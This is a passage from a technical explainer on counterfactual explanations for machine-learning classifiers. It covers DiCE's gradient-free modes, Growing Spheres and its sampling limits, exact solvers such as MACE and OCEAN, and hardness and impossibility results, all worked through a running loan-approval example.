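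These results are weak evidence about human understanding, because people may not reason like a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the loan example, suppose the classifier is given two cases with savings of $25,000, a salary of $75,000 that the bank refuses and a salary of $100,000 that it accepts. The classifier would label a salary of $88,000 as accepted because it is closer to $100,000, but the bank would refuse it because the score would be only $213,000. A person who had read that $100,000 would be enough probably wouldn't conclude that $88,000 is enough.

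The test also gives little evidence that diversity helps. DiCE's sets scored about the same as those from restarts or from DiCE without its diversity term, except on LendingClub. Scores rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for the classifier on these datasets. They call a study with people the gold standard and leave it to future work, along with the question of whether too many options make choosing harder.

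Varied sets can also give a different impression from LIME of which features matter. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues scored each feature by how often it changed across a set. On German-Credit, the two highest-scoring features under DiCE ranked 13th and 18th under LIME, and this pattern held for 98% of the test inputs. A feature that changes often in a DiCE set does not necessarily have a large effect on the model, since the diversity term rewards changes to different features.

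### The library's gradient-free modes

The original algorithm needs access to the model's gradients, which Mothilal and colleagues list as a limitation. The library now also has three modes that work without gradients: random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a search of the training data. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* recommends these for models from the Python library scikit-learn.

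InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* runs all three on the same case. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts a low income for a single 27-year-old man with a school education who works 40 hours a week in a blue-collar job.

**Random sampling.** The procedure in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random* is:

1. Draw 1,000 random values for each feature from its permitted range, independently of the other features.
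2. Make 1,000 copies of the person's profile and replace one randomly chosen feature in each copy with a drawn value.
3. Run the copies through the model and keep the valid ones, without duplicates.
4. Replace another randomly chosen feature in every copy and test again. After at least two rounds, stop once there are enough valid profiles.
5. If there are more than the user requested, pick among them at random, then restore small changes as in the gradient version.

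These steps use neither the distance from the person nor the determinant, so the parameter list in InterpretML's *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package* marks the proximity and diversity weights as ignored in this mode. Because the selection is random, the program can discard a counterfactual that changes one feature and keep one that changes two.

For the 27-year-old, the first run returned counterfactuals in which he was 39 with a professional degree or 85 with an associate degree. A run with a different random seed returned four counterfactuals, all with an associate degree, at ages 61, 67, 72 and 87. These four are distinct rows of data but amount to the same advice, which he can't follow for decades.

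**Genetic search.** This mode improves a population of candidate profiles over many rounds. According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_genetic*, it works as follows:

1. Start with ten times as many profiles as the user requested. By default these come from nearby training cases that the model puts in the desired class, with random valid profiles to fill any gaps.
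2. Score each profile by adding a penalty for a wrong prediction, its weighted distance from the person and the weighted share of features it changes.
3. Keep the best profiles, as many as the user requested.
4. Create the rest of the next population by combining pairs of existing profiles. Each feature has a 40% chance of coming from one parent, a 40% chance of coming from the other and a 20% chance of mutating, which means taking a new value.
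5. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, or stop earlier if the requested profiles are valid and the best score has barely changed for several rounds.

The parameter list describes the diversity weight as active in this mode, but the scoring code does not use it. The search removes exact duplicates but does not penalize near-copies. Mutation also adds less variety than it could. In the documented code, the random draw for a continuous feature has the minimum as both of its limits, so a mutated feature always takes its lowest permitted value.

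All four counterfactuals for the 27-year-old included marriage and more education. When InterpretML allowed only work, education and hours to change, and requested two counterfactuals, both combined a bachelor's degree with a white-collar job, one at 70 hours a week and the other at 71. The determinant in the original objective penalises such near-copies.

**Searching the training data.** The remaining mode returns actual cases:

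1. Run the model on every training case and keep those in the desired class.
2. Store them in a KD-tree, a data structure for finding nearby points quickly.
3. Look up the cases nearest to the person, discard those that break the user's restrictions and return up to the number requested.

The results are plausible because they are real cases, but they may not be feasible. When InterpretML fixed the man's marital status, race and gender, the search found only one counterfactual, a 25-year-old with an associate degree and a sales job, which would require the man to become two years younger. When age was limited to 30–50 and hours to 40–60, the search found none. The code also builds the tree without rescaling continuous features, so a salary in dollars could outweigh every other feature.

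### Which algorithm a paper calls DiCE

All these algorithms share one interface in the library, and a single InterpretML setting selects which one to run. Results reported for "DiCE" may therefore come from the original gradient method, random sampling or another mode.

Descriptions of DiCE do not always make clear which version is meant. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives the original objective, with its determinant and gradient descent, but also calls DiCE model-agnostic, a term the library uses only for its gradient-free modes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tests DiCE on ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and attributes its sparse results to explicit optimisation for sparsity. That description fits only the library's genetic and KD-tree modes, because the original objective has no sparsity term and random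 sampling ignores the sparsity weight.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) reports using random sampling, labelled "DiCE random" in its results. The validity of this method was 55% on a dataset of law students, compared with nearly 100% reported by Mothilal and colleagues on their own datasets. The two figures come from different algorithms and different data, so the lower one is not evidence against the gradient method.

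## Growing Spheres: random sampling outward from the input

The random-sampling mode in the DiCE library draws new values from a feature's whole permitted range, so the valid profiles it finds may be far from the person's own. Growing Spheres also samples at random, but it starts close to the input and moves outward only when it finds no nearby point that changes the decision.

Laugel and colleagues designed the method for users who know very little about the model. Their example is a physician who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing what kind of model it runs on or which patients' data its developers trained it on. The physician does know which features the tool takes and what they mean, and can submit as many altered cases as necessary. Wachter's method would not work here, because the physician has no gradients and no data for calculating the MADs.

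Growing Spheres assumes that all features are on the same scale, which requires some knowledge of their ranges. It is meant to explain the classifier's decision whether or not that decision is correct, and Laugel and colleagues accept that some of the resulting profiles may be absurd.

They look for the valid x′ that minimises this cost:

c(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + γ‖x − x′‖₀

The first term is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The second is the number of changed features, multiplied by a weight γ. Their sum is hard to minimise directly, because it drops by γ whenever a feature returns to exactly its original value, and only the model's decisions are available. Growing Spheres therefore handles the terms separately, first looking for a close valid point and then undoing as many of the changes as it can. Laugel and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, but neither stage uses it, so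 its value doesn't affect the result.

### Stage one: from a ball to a series of shells

The first stage has two settings, a starting radius η and a number of draws n:

1. Draw n random points within distance η of the input and run them through the model.
2. If any of them is valid, halve η and draw again. Repeat until a ball produces no valid point.
3. Draw n points from the shell between η and 2η. If none is valid, move on to the shell between 2η and 3η, and so on.
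4. When a shell produces valid points, keep the one closest to the input.

Halving the radius corrects for a first ball that is too large. A sample from such a ball may contain valid points near the edge but miss a part of the decision boundary much closer to the input.

To draw a point, the program picks a random direction, with all directions equally likely, and then a random distance between the inner and outer radius. Laugel and colleagues describe the resulting points as uniform over the shell. That is nearly true of a thin shell but not of the first ball. With two features, half the points land within half the radius, which is only a quarter of the ball's area. The extra draws near the centre are useful because the search is for points close to the input. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022), which builds on Growing Spheres, instead raises a uniform random number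 to the power 1/d, where d is the number of features. This spreads points evenly through a ball, but with 58 features it puts half of them in the outermost 1.2% of the radius.

In the loan example, with both features measured in dollars, the nearest counterfactual adds $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the balance, at a distance of about $4,903. Suppose the search starts with a radius of $8,000. The first ball contains valid points, so the search halves the radius to $4,000. No point that close is valid, so the search next samples the shell between $4,000 and $8,000, which contains the nearest counterfactual.

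### A shell missing from the first pseudocode

The pseudocode in the 2017 preprint skips that shell. It sets the limits to η and 2η but moves both outward before drawing any points, so the first shell it samples runs from 2η to 3η. In the loan example, this is $8,000 to $12,000, and the search would return a point at least 63% farther from the input than the nearest counterfactual.

The error matters most after η has been halved. The last ball that produced a valid point had a radius of twice the new η, and the smaller ball produced none, so the valid points already found are almost certainly in the shell that the pseudocode skips. If η is never halved and is small, such as the 0.001 that Laugel and colleagues used, the skipped shell matters only if the boundary passes through it.

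The published version, *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018), reversed the two steps, so the search samples each shell before moving outward. Programs based on the preprint may still contain the gap. The *Reference* manual for CounterfactualExplanations, a package for the Julia programming language, describes the halving and the expansion but not where the first shell begins, so users have to check the code.

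*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) also uses both phases, but accepts only points that are both valid and robust to changes in the model. In its illustration, some of the five candidates sampled from a large sphere are acceptable, so the search halves the radius. It finds none in the smaller sphere, so it samples outward until it finds two and returns the one closer to the input.

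### Stage two: undoing the smallest changes

A random point almost always differs from the input in every feature. The second stage finds the feature that changed least, restores its original value and runs the profile through the model again. If the profile is still valid, the program does the same with the next smallest change. It stops as soon as the decision flips back, and returns the last valid profile. Laugel and colleagues call this a naive heuristic, based on the idea that the smallest changes probably matter least to the decision.

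Suppose the closest valid draw for the loan applicant adds $600 to the salary and $5,050 to the balance, a distance of about $5,086. Its score is $225,850. Restoring the salary to its original value lowers the score to $225,250, which is still enough for approval. Restoring the balance as well would get the application refused again, so the program returns only the $5,050 increase in the balance.

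The exact nearest counterfactual keeps both changes, because its score is exactly $225,000 and removing the $962 raise would leave the applicant $962 short. The random draw ends up sparser because it overshot the boundary by more than its salary change contributed. The size of the overshoot varies randomly, so two runs for the same applicant can return different numbers of changes.

The stage can also stop too soon. For example, a draw might add $5,200 to the salary and $5,050 to the balance. The balance change is smaller, so the program tries to restore the balance first. The score falls to $205,200, the bank refuses, and the program returns both changes without trying to restore the salary, even though the balance change alone would have been enough. Which change counts as smallest also depends on the common scale, so rescaling the features can alter the result.

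CounterfactualExplanations describes its version of this stage as restoring features until the predicted label matches the original. Followed literally, this procedure would return a profile that the model classifies as refused. The original pseudocode avoids this by saving each profile before restoring the next feature.

Some software may omit the second stage. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) describe only the sampling in their paper on *CARLA*, a Python library for comparing recourse methods. In their tests, this version was fast but left several unnecessary changes in a typical counterfactual.

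### What random draws can miss

Suppose valid points fill a share p of a shell, so that each draw has a probability p of landing on one. The probability that all n draws miss is:

(1 − p)^n

With the 10,000 draws per shell that Laugel and colleagues used, the search almost never misses a region that fills a thousandth of the shell. The chance of a miss rises to 37% if the region fills a ten-thousandth of the shell, and to 90% if it fills a hundred-thousandth. CounterfactualExplanations draws only 100 points by default, so it would have a 37% chance of missing a region that fills a hundredth of the shell.

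If the samples drawn in a shell miss a region, the search moves outward and does not return to that shell. A region that extends through many thin shells can be sampled in each of them, but a small pocket close to the input may span only a few. Random forests can produce such pockets because they divide the input space into boxes, some very narrow.

With many features, the search can go far past the nearest counterfactual even when there are no pockets. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the input. At radius r, a draw is valid only if its direction points closely enough towards the boundary, which happens with probability:

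p(r) = ½ I((d − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at 1 − (D/r)²

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics software. With two features, about 9% of directions cross the boundary when r is 4% larger than D. With more features, a random direction divides its length among more of them, and the part that points towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d of the whole, which is 13% for 58 features and less than 4% for 784.

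The table shows how far out the search has to go, as a multiple of D, before the expected number of valid draws reaches one. The figures are calculations for a flat boundary with 10,000 draws per shell, not experimental results. The first column of results is for a single shell. The other two include the draws from all the shells of thickness 0.001 out to that point, since each shell has a small chance of producing a valid draw.

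| Features | One shell alone | All shells, D = 0.1 | All shells, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 58 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 784 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

Combining the draws from all the shells helps, especially when the boundary is farther away and the search passes through more of them. But with 58 features, the first valid draw is still likely to be almost twice as far away as the nearest counterfactual, and with 784 features about six times as far.

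The number of queries also becomes large. With 58 features and D = 0.1, reaching 1.9 times the distance takes about 190 shells, or 1.9 million queries. With 784 features and D = 1, the search needs about 58 million queries. A physician could not submit that many cases by hand, and a lender that charges for or limits queries would rule out the search at these settings.

Stage two can considerably shorten these distances, which are measured at the end of stage one. Suppose the decision depends on only one of the 58 features. The first valid draw changes that feature by at least D and each of the other 57 by about a fifth of D. The program undoes the smaller changes first. Since none of them affects the decision, only the change to the relevant feature remains, and it is only slightly larger than D. If the decision depends about equally on all 58 features, the program can undo far fewer changes,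 and the result stays much farther from the input than the nearest counterfactual. Growing Spheres therefore handles many features best when only a few of them affect the decision near the input.

### Moving back towards the input

Once the search has found a valid point, an extra step that takes little computation can bring it closer to the original input. The model rejects the original input and accepts the valid point, so its decision must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and binary search can find such a point. rocelib includes a recourse method built on the same idea, which searches between the person's profile and one that the model accepts.

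For the draw that adds $600 to the salary and $5,050 to the balance, ten queries narrow the crossing point to an interval of about $5. The decision switches at about $580 more salary and $4,884 more balance, a distance of $4,918 from the input and only $15 farther than the nearest counterfactual.

The order of the steps affects the result. Bisection leaves the profile on the boundary, where removing the raise would push its score below the threshold, so stage two can no longer remove it. If the program restores the salary first and then bisects, it gets a balance increase of almost exactly $5,000, which is slightly farther from the input but changes only one feature.

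Bisection shortens the step without changing its direction. In the calculations for 58 and 784 features, the first valid draw is just past the boundary, so moving back along the same line would save only about 5% of the distance. Most of the excess distance comes from sideways movement, which bisection would shrink by the same 5% or so. Bisection helps more when the shells are thick or when a draw lands well inside the accepted region.

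### Predicting which articles become popular

Laugel and colleagues first tried the method on 39,644 articles from the news site Mashable. A random forest used 58 numerical features, such as the number of words in the title and the popularity of the keywords, to predict whether an article had more than 1,400 shares. They trained it on 70% of the articles, and according to the 2018 version, its accuracy on the rest was 69%.

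The forest predicted that an article titled "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular. Growing Spheres changed two features to reverse that prediction. The article would have needed 2,016 more shares for the least shared Mashable article it referred to, and an increase of 913 in an average of the highest share counts for its keywords. An author could try to reach such values by choosing other references and keywords, but cannot set them directly.

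The preprint reports explanations for all 11,893 test articles. In 80% of cases, the explanation changed at most 9 of the 58 features, and the maximum was 17. The 2018 version reports slightly higher figures, 10 and 20, for the same number of articles. Neither version explains the difference, though repeated runs of a random search can produce different results.

These counts show that the second stage removes most of the changes that random sampling introduces. They don't show how many changes were necessary, because the stage can stop too soon and a better starting point might have needed fewer. Neither version compares the results with another method or with the true nearest counterfactuals, so the experiment provides little evidence about proximity. Laugel and colleagues also point out that explanations for different articles can involve different features, so a maximum of 17 does not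 mean the forest relies on only 17 features.

### Turning an 8 into a 9

The second experiment used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so each image had 784 features. A support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, distinguished 8s from 9s with high accuracy. The natural way to turn a 9 into an 8 is to close its lower loop, so Laugel and colleagues expected most of the changes to be in the bottom left of the image.

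In the preprint's examples, many of the changed pixels were in the bottom left, where a stroke would close the loop and turn a 9 into an 8, but others were in unrelated places such as the top right corner. Across the 3,528 test images, no explanation changed more than 62 pixels, or 7.9% of the image. The altered images were valid but not convincing, and a person would probably still have read one of the supposed 8s as a 9 with some noise. The 2018 version describes its examples less favourably: the changed pixels are spread across the picture, and those in the bottom left are too faint to form a line.

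Laugel and colleagues suggest that the stray pixels may be evidence that the classifier learned an inaccurate boundary. The decision flips after such small changes, which supports this, since a person would still read the same digit. But the position of the stray pixels is weaker evidence, because the search may have put them there. Every draw changes all 784 pixels at random, and the second stage stops at the first restoration that flips the decision back, so some large random changes can remain even if the classifier barely responds to them. Running the search several times on the same image would help separate the two explanations. Pixels that change in every run probably matter to the classifier, while those that change in only some runs are more likely to be sampling noise.

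### Validity without nearness or plausibility

Any point that Growing Spheres returns is guaranteed to be valid if the method is implemented as published and the model always gives the same answer to the same query. The first stage keeps only a point that the model has put in the other class, and the second resets a feature to its original value only if the point stays in that class. Wachter's method can stop just short of the boundary. The guarantee covers only the exact profile that the model tested, so a profile rounded afterwards needs another check, as with DiCE.

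The guarantee also depends on the search finding a counterfactual. If the model gives every input the same decision, the original algorithm never stops. Implementations therefore limit the search. CounterfactualExplanations stops after 1,000 iterations by default. The page on relax's *Growing Sphere* lists a default of 100 steps of 0.05, which would extend the search to a distance of 5. Reaching such a limit doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists.

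The nearest counterfactual is no farther from the input than the point Growing Spheres returns. The search can't establish a minimum distance, because the random samples may have missed a closer region of counterfactuals.

The search does not favour plausible profiles either, because it samples in every direction without reference to data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) examines the risk that it ends in a region that no correctly classified case supports. Like Wachter's method, continuous sampling produces fractional values for categories. CARLA avoids this by drawing only 0 or 1 for such features, but a category can then flip completely while the radius is still small. CARLA also lets users leave immutable features out of the search.

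Other variants sample from a different region. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* stretches the sphere into an ellipse that extends farther along a chosen set of features, so its counterfactuals tend to change those features more than the rest. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) compresses the input with a neural network trained on data, samples around the compressed version, and converts the samples back into ordinary features. This is meant to keep the counterfactuals closer to real cases, but it needs training data, which the physician in the original example does not have.

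## Mathematical results: what can be guaranteed about validity and nearness

Of the three methods, only Growing Spheres guarantees a valid counterfactual. None guarantees the nearest one in practice, though Wachter and colleagues' method would under ideal conditions. The table applies to models that always return the same output for the same input.

| | Wachter | DiCE (gradient version) | Growing Spheres |
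|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Not guaranteed, because the score can stop just short of the target | Not guaranteed, because the search can hit its step limit and rounding can flip the decision | Guaranteed for the exact profile returned |
| Nearness | Only if every minimisation is global and λ grows without limit | None, because the safety margin and the diversity term push profiles outward | None, because a closer region may have escaped the samples |
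| Termination | Needs a step limit, since raising λ may never bring the score close enough | At most 5,000 steps | Ends with probability 1 if valid points fill at least a fixed share of every distant shell |
| Constraints | Ranges hold if the program clamps the features | Ranges and fixed features hold in the library's version | None in the original, but software can leave features out of the draws |

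In the loan example, close to half of every large shell is valid, so Growing Spheres is certain to stop eventually. If the only valid points lie in a small, isolated region, the search is not guaranteed to stop, because it can miss that region.

### When the penalty leads to the nearest counterfactual

Suppose the nearest profile that hits the target score lies at distance D. Its penalty is zero, so the value of Wachter and colleagues' expression there is simply D. The lowest point of the expression, x_λ, cannot have a higher value:

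λ(f(x_λ) − y′)² + d(x, x_λ) ≤ D

Because neither term can be negative, the distance of x_λ is at most D, and its score differs from the target by at most √(D/λ). This difference shrinks to zero as λ grows. If the score is continuous, the lowest points x_λ therefore approach a nearest counterfactual.

In the loan example, D is 0.76 under the MAD-scaled distance. With the score in thousands of dollars and λ = 1, the inequality allows a miss of up to $870. The actual miss is only $15, but the inequality holds for any model.

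The argument fails if the search settles in a local minimum, because the comparison with D applies only to the lowest point overall.

A program could avoid the need for an unlimited λ by penalising the decision instead of the score, adding λ to the objective for every refused profile and nothing for an accepted one. Any λ above D would then be enough, because every refused profile would have a higher objective value than the nearest counterfactual. However, this penalty jumps at the decision boundary and gives no useful gradient.

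### A certificate from the steepness of the score

A simple calculation can show how close a proposed counterfactual is to the nearest one. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. A counterfactual x′ has to close the gap between the person's score and the threshold, so:

gap ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

So no counterfactual can be closer than gap / L. In the loan example, each dollar of salary adds 1 to the score and each dollar of balance adds 5, so under straight-line distance L is √(1² + 5²) = √26. The lower limit is 25,000 / √26 = $4,903, which equals the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

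In the earlier example, one run of Growing Spheres returned a balance increase of $5,050. The certificate proves that this is at most 3% farther than necessary, and it doesn't require finding the nearest point.

If L is ten times too high, the certificate's lower limit on distance is ten times too low. For a neural network, multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a safe value of L, but this is usually far above the true rate. For a random forest, no finite L exists because the score jumps at each threshold.

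### How exact solvers prove an answer

Exact solvers find a counterfactual and also prove that no closer one exists. For linear models, Russell and Ustun and colleagues used integer programming, which can handle features that change only in steps. Suppose the loan applicant's salary can change only in steps of $10,000 and the balance only in steps of $2,000, with MADs of $20,000 and $6,600. A solver could proceed as follows:

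1. Ignore the steps. The best change is $5,000 more in the bank, at a distance of 0.76. This isn't a multiple of $2,000, so the solver considers increases of at least $6,000 and at most $4,000 separately.
2. With at least $6,000, the balance alone is enough. The distance is 0.91, and this is a permitted answer.
3. With at most $4,000, the best change without steps adds a $5,000 raise, at a distance of 0.86. A better answer might exist here, so the solver splits again, into no raise and a raise of at least $10,000.
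4. Without a raise, the bank refuses. With a raise of at least $10,000, the distance is at least 0.95, which is already worse than 0.91.

Nothing remains to check, so $6,000 more in the bank is the nearest permitted change. Solvers use the same procedure, called branch and bound, on problems with thousands of variables.

MACE, which Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, translates the model into a logical formula instead. It then uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any valid profile lies within a distance δ, and narrows δ by binary search. For the original loan problem, the solver finds no valid profile within 0.5 or 0.75 but finds one within 0.875, so the nearest counterfactual lies between 0.75 and 0.875. Each negative result proves that no counterfactual lies within that distance. MACE scales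 distances from 0 to 1, so ten checks reach a tolerance of 0.001 and seventeen reach 0.00001.

The formula can describe trees, linear models and neural networks, but solving it for neural networks is slow. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs its input if the input is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). Twenty such neurons have up to 2²⁰, or about a million, on/off combinations, and the solver may have to rule out many of them. For networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, Karimi and colleagues report average times from 100 seconds to more than 12 hours per counterfactual at the finest tolerance, depending on the dataset and distance.

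### A forest written as linear constraints

OCEAN, the solver that Parmentier and Vidal (2021) present in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, uses mixed-integer programming, which combines whole-number and continuous variables. Suppose a lender has three trees and grants a loan if at least two vote for it:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the balance is above $29,000.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the salary is above $90,000.
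- Tree 3 votes yes if the balance is above $27,000 and the salary is above $80,000.

The applicant again earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The encoding has five parts:

1. **Paths.** One unit flows into the top of each tree and out through a leaf. For tree 1, no₁ + yes₁ = 1. A variable that must be 0 or 1 sends the flow left or right at each level, so it cannot split.
2. **Votes.** yes₁ + yes₂ + yes₃ ≥ 2.
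3. **Feature values.** The thresholds divide the balance into three segments, and the variables m₀ ≥ m₁ ≥ m₂, each between 0 and 1, record how full each segment is. If R is the width of the top segment, balance = 27,000m₀ + 2,000m₁ + Rm₂. Salary works the same way.
4. **Consistency.** A yes from tree 1 requires a full middle segment and something in the top one, so m₁ ≥ yes₁ and m₂ ≥ ε × yes₁, where ε is a tiny positive number. A no requires an empty top segment, so m₂ ≤ 1 − no₁. The other splits add similar constraints.
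5. **Objective.** Minimise the distance from the applicant.

Getting a favorable output from both trees 1 and 3 requires just over $4,000 more in the bank and a raise of just over $5,000, at a distance of 0.86. The other two pairs of trees require distances of 1.05 and 1.36, so the solver returns the first option.

The example also shows how a heuristic can fail. Feature Tweaking, an older method, looks for changes that alter the path through one tree at a time, then checks the whole forest. Here every such change yields only one vote, so the method finds nothing. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests on eight datasets, it found no counterfactuals on two, and those it found on the other six were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones.

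The encoding grows with the number of trees, their depth and the number of distinct thresholds. To represent the paths through the trees, OCEAN needs only one 0/1 variable per level of each tree, which comes to 500 variables for 100 trees of depth 5. On forests of that size, it took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds per counterfactual. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of the datasets and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the other four.

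Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) describe a newer, even faster solver in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*. It uses constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals between thresholds. On ten datasets, its median time for forests of the same size was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, including the time to build the problem, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN.

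Exact solvers can also enforce restrictions and prove when no counterfactual satisfies them. Restrictions may greatly increase the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues found that, for a random forest on the Adult-Income data, the nearest counterfactual under the L1 distance changed the person's age in 20% of cases. When they ruled out such changes, the nearest remaining counterfactual was on average twice as far away.

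A proof of nearness does not make a counterfactual plausible either. Khouna, Emine and colleagues checked their solver's answers with an isolation forest, a method for detecting outliers. The share that passed ranged from 18% to 96% across the datasets. Making the test a constraint raised the share to 100%, but median solving times rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

### Which models make the problem hard

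Whether an exact search can always be fast depends on the type of model. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey the known results, most of which assume yes/no features. The results for linear classifiers and neural networks come from Barceló and colleagues (2020).

| Model | Difficulty of finding the nearest counterfactual |
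|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature moves the decision in only one direction) | Polynomial time |
| ReLU neural network | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-complete for yes/no features; for continuous features, NP-complete under L1 distance but polynomial under straight-line distance |
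| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would provide one for all of them. Most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones.

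With yes/no features and a linear score, changing a feature shifts the score by a fixed amount. A program can therefore change the fewest features by making the most helpful changes first until the score passes the threshold. If some changes are harder than others and the goal is to minimize total difficulty, this method can fail, and the problem becomes a version of the NP-hard knapsack problem. This is one reason to use integer programming even for linear models.

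Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for a single decision tree because a program can measure the distance to every leaf. For a forest, the program has to consider combinations of leaves, and 100 trees with 32 leaves each have up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Artelt and colleagues also prove that even approximate answers can be hard to find. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". For a forest, the argument runs as follows:

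1. Build one tree per clause. It outputs 0 if the clause holds and a huge number if it fails. The tree for the example clause outputs the huge number only when x₁ is true, x₂ is false and x₃ is true.
2. Average the trees' outputs, and ask for a counterfactual with a score of 0. Only an input that satisfies every clause has that score.
3. Make the huge number so large that missing the target would cost more than any distance multiplied by the permitted approximation factor.

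If the clauses can all hold, an algorithm that stays within that factor must return an input that satisfies them, so it solves 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a factor, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the forest. The same result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and for nearest-neighbour models.

The proof relies on models for which finding any input with the target score is hard. A lender rarely has that problem, because any customer it has already accepted is a valid counterfactual, but finding the nearest counterfactual can still be hard.

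Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved quickly in typical cases, as OCEAN's times show. Worst-case results also don't show that heuristics usually give poor answers. Artelt and colleagues call for more research on average cases and on continuous features, for which they know of few results.

### How far DiCE's answers are from the nearest

Exact solvers let researchers measure how far heuristics overshoot. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) compared several methods on random forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5. They used five datasets, 1,000 inputs for each forest and five random seeds. DiCE ran in a gradient-free sampling mode, so its results don't apply to the original gradient algorithm.

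Their own method divides the input space into boxes where the forest's decision is constant. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point in any box with the desired decision. To find it quickly while keeping the answer exact, the program groups the boxes into larger ones and skips any group whose nearest point is farther away than the best box found so far.

The table gives DiCE's distance as a multiple of the smallest possible distance, counting only valid results. Times are for 1,000 counterfactuals and include preparation.

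| Dataset | DiCE's distance | DiCE's failures | DiCE | OCEAN | Counterfactual map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.8 | 2.2% | 1,951 s | 1,146 s | 602 s |
| COMPAS | 1.0 | 15.1% | 1,483 s | 624 s | 2 s |
| FICO credit risk | 1.3 | 16.6% | 1,885 s | 1,279 s | 19 s |
| Pima diabetes | 4.4 | 1.0% | 1,278 s | 42,997 s | 500 s |
| Seeds | 4.8 | 1.0% | 866 s | 5,072 s | 129 s |

DiCE came closest to the optimum on COMPAS and FICO, where all the features are categories or yes/no values. Such features allow only a few different distances, which probably explains why DiCE exceeded the optimum by so little. With numerical features, a random draw can easily go well past the threshold. In one breast cancer example, raising a single cell measurement from 4 to 5 was enough to change the prediction. DiCE raised it to 7 and raised another measurement by 1, a total change of 4 instead of 1.

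These ratios evaluate DiCE on nearness, which its sampling mode doesn't optimize because it picks among valid profiles at random. They still show that presenting its results as the smallest change needed can be misleading.

The map is most useful for a model that must answer many queries. On the breast cancer data, preparation took 557 seconds, so the map takes less total time than OCEAN only after about 500 counterfactuals. The diabetes map used about 3.2 gigabytes of memory, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the forest.

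An exact answer may not be unique. For another breast cancer case, OCEAN and the map returned different profiles, both at the minimum distance of 8. A measurement that was raised in one profile was unchanged in the other.

### Properties that no method can combine

Some guarantees are impossible for any algorithm, however much time it has. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them cannot hold for every classifier. One of these combinations is:

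- **Success:** every case gets an explanation.
- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only values that the person doesn't already have.
- **Strong validity:** anyone with those values gets a different decision, whatever their other features are.

The nearest counterfactual is valid only in the weaker sense that it changes the decision if the person's other features stay the same. A balance of $30,000 gets the applicant the loan at a salary of $75,000, but not at $70,000. A balance of $45,000 would be enough at any salary, but the applicant would have to add $20,000 instead of $5,000.

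Sometimes no explanation is strongly valid. Suppose a lender accepts only people who have a credit card and no outstanding loan, and it refuses an applicant who has neither. "Have a credit card" isn't strongly valid, because the lender also refuses people with both a card and a loan. Adding "and no outstanding loan" would fix this, but novelty rules it out because the applicant already has no loan.

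The same lender also cannot give every refused applicant the same explanation if it must contain only values new to the applicant. An applicant with neither a card nor a loan needs to get a card, while one with both needs to pay off the loan. Together, they already have every possible value, so no value is new to both.

An explanation could instead consist of values the person already has, chosen so that replacing them with any others would change the decision. No such explanation exists for the original loan applicant. It is false that the applicant would have got the loan with any balance other than $25,000, because the bank would also refuse someone with $24,000.

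Amgoud and Cooper place Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE among the distance-based methods, which offer success, novelty and the weaker form of validity. This classification applies to idealised versions that always find a nearest counterfactual, and the actual searches may not find one.

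## Benchmarks: the three methods on the same data and models

Benchmarks run several methods on the same cases to measure how often each one fails on ordinary data, which mathematical guarantees don't show. CARLA, a Python library that Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, came with an early benchmark of eleven methods, including Wachter's method, DiCE and Growing Spheres.

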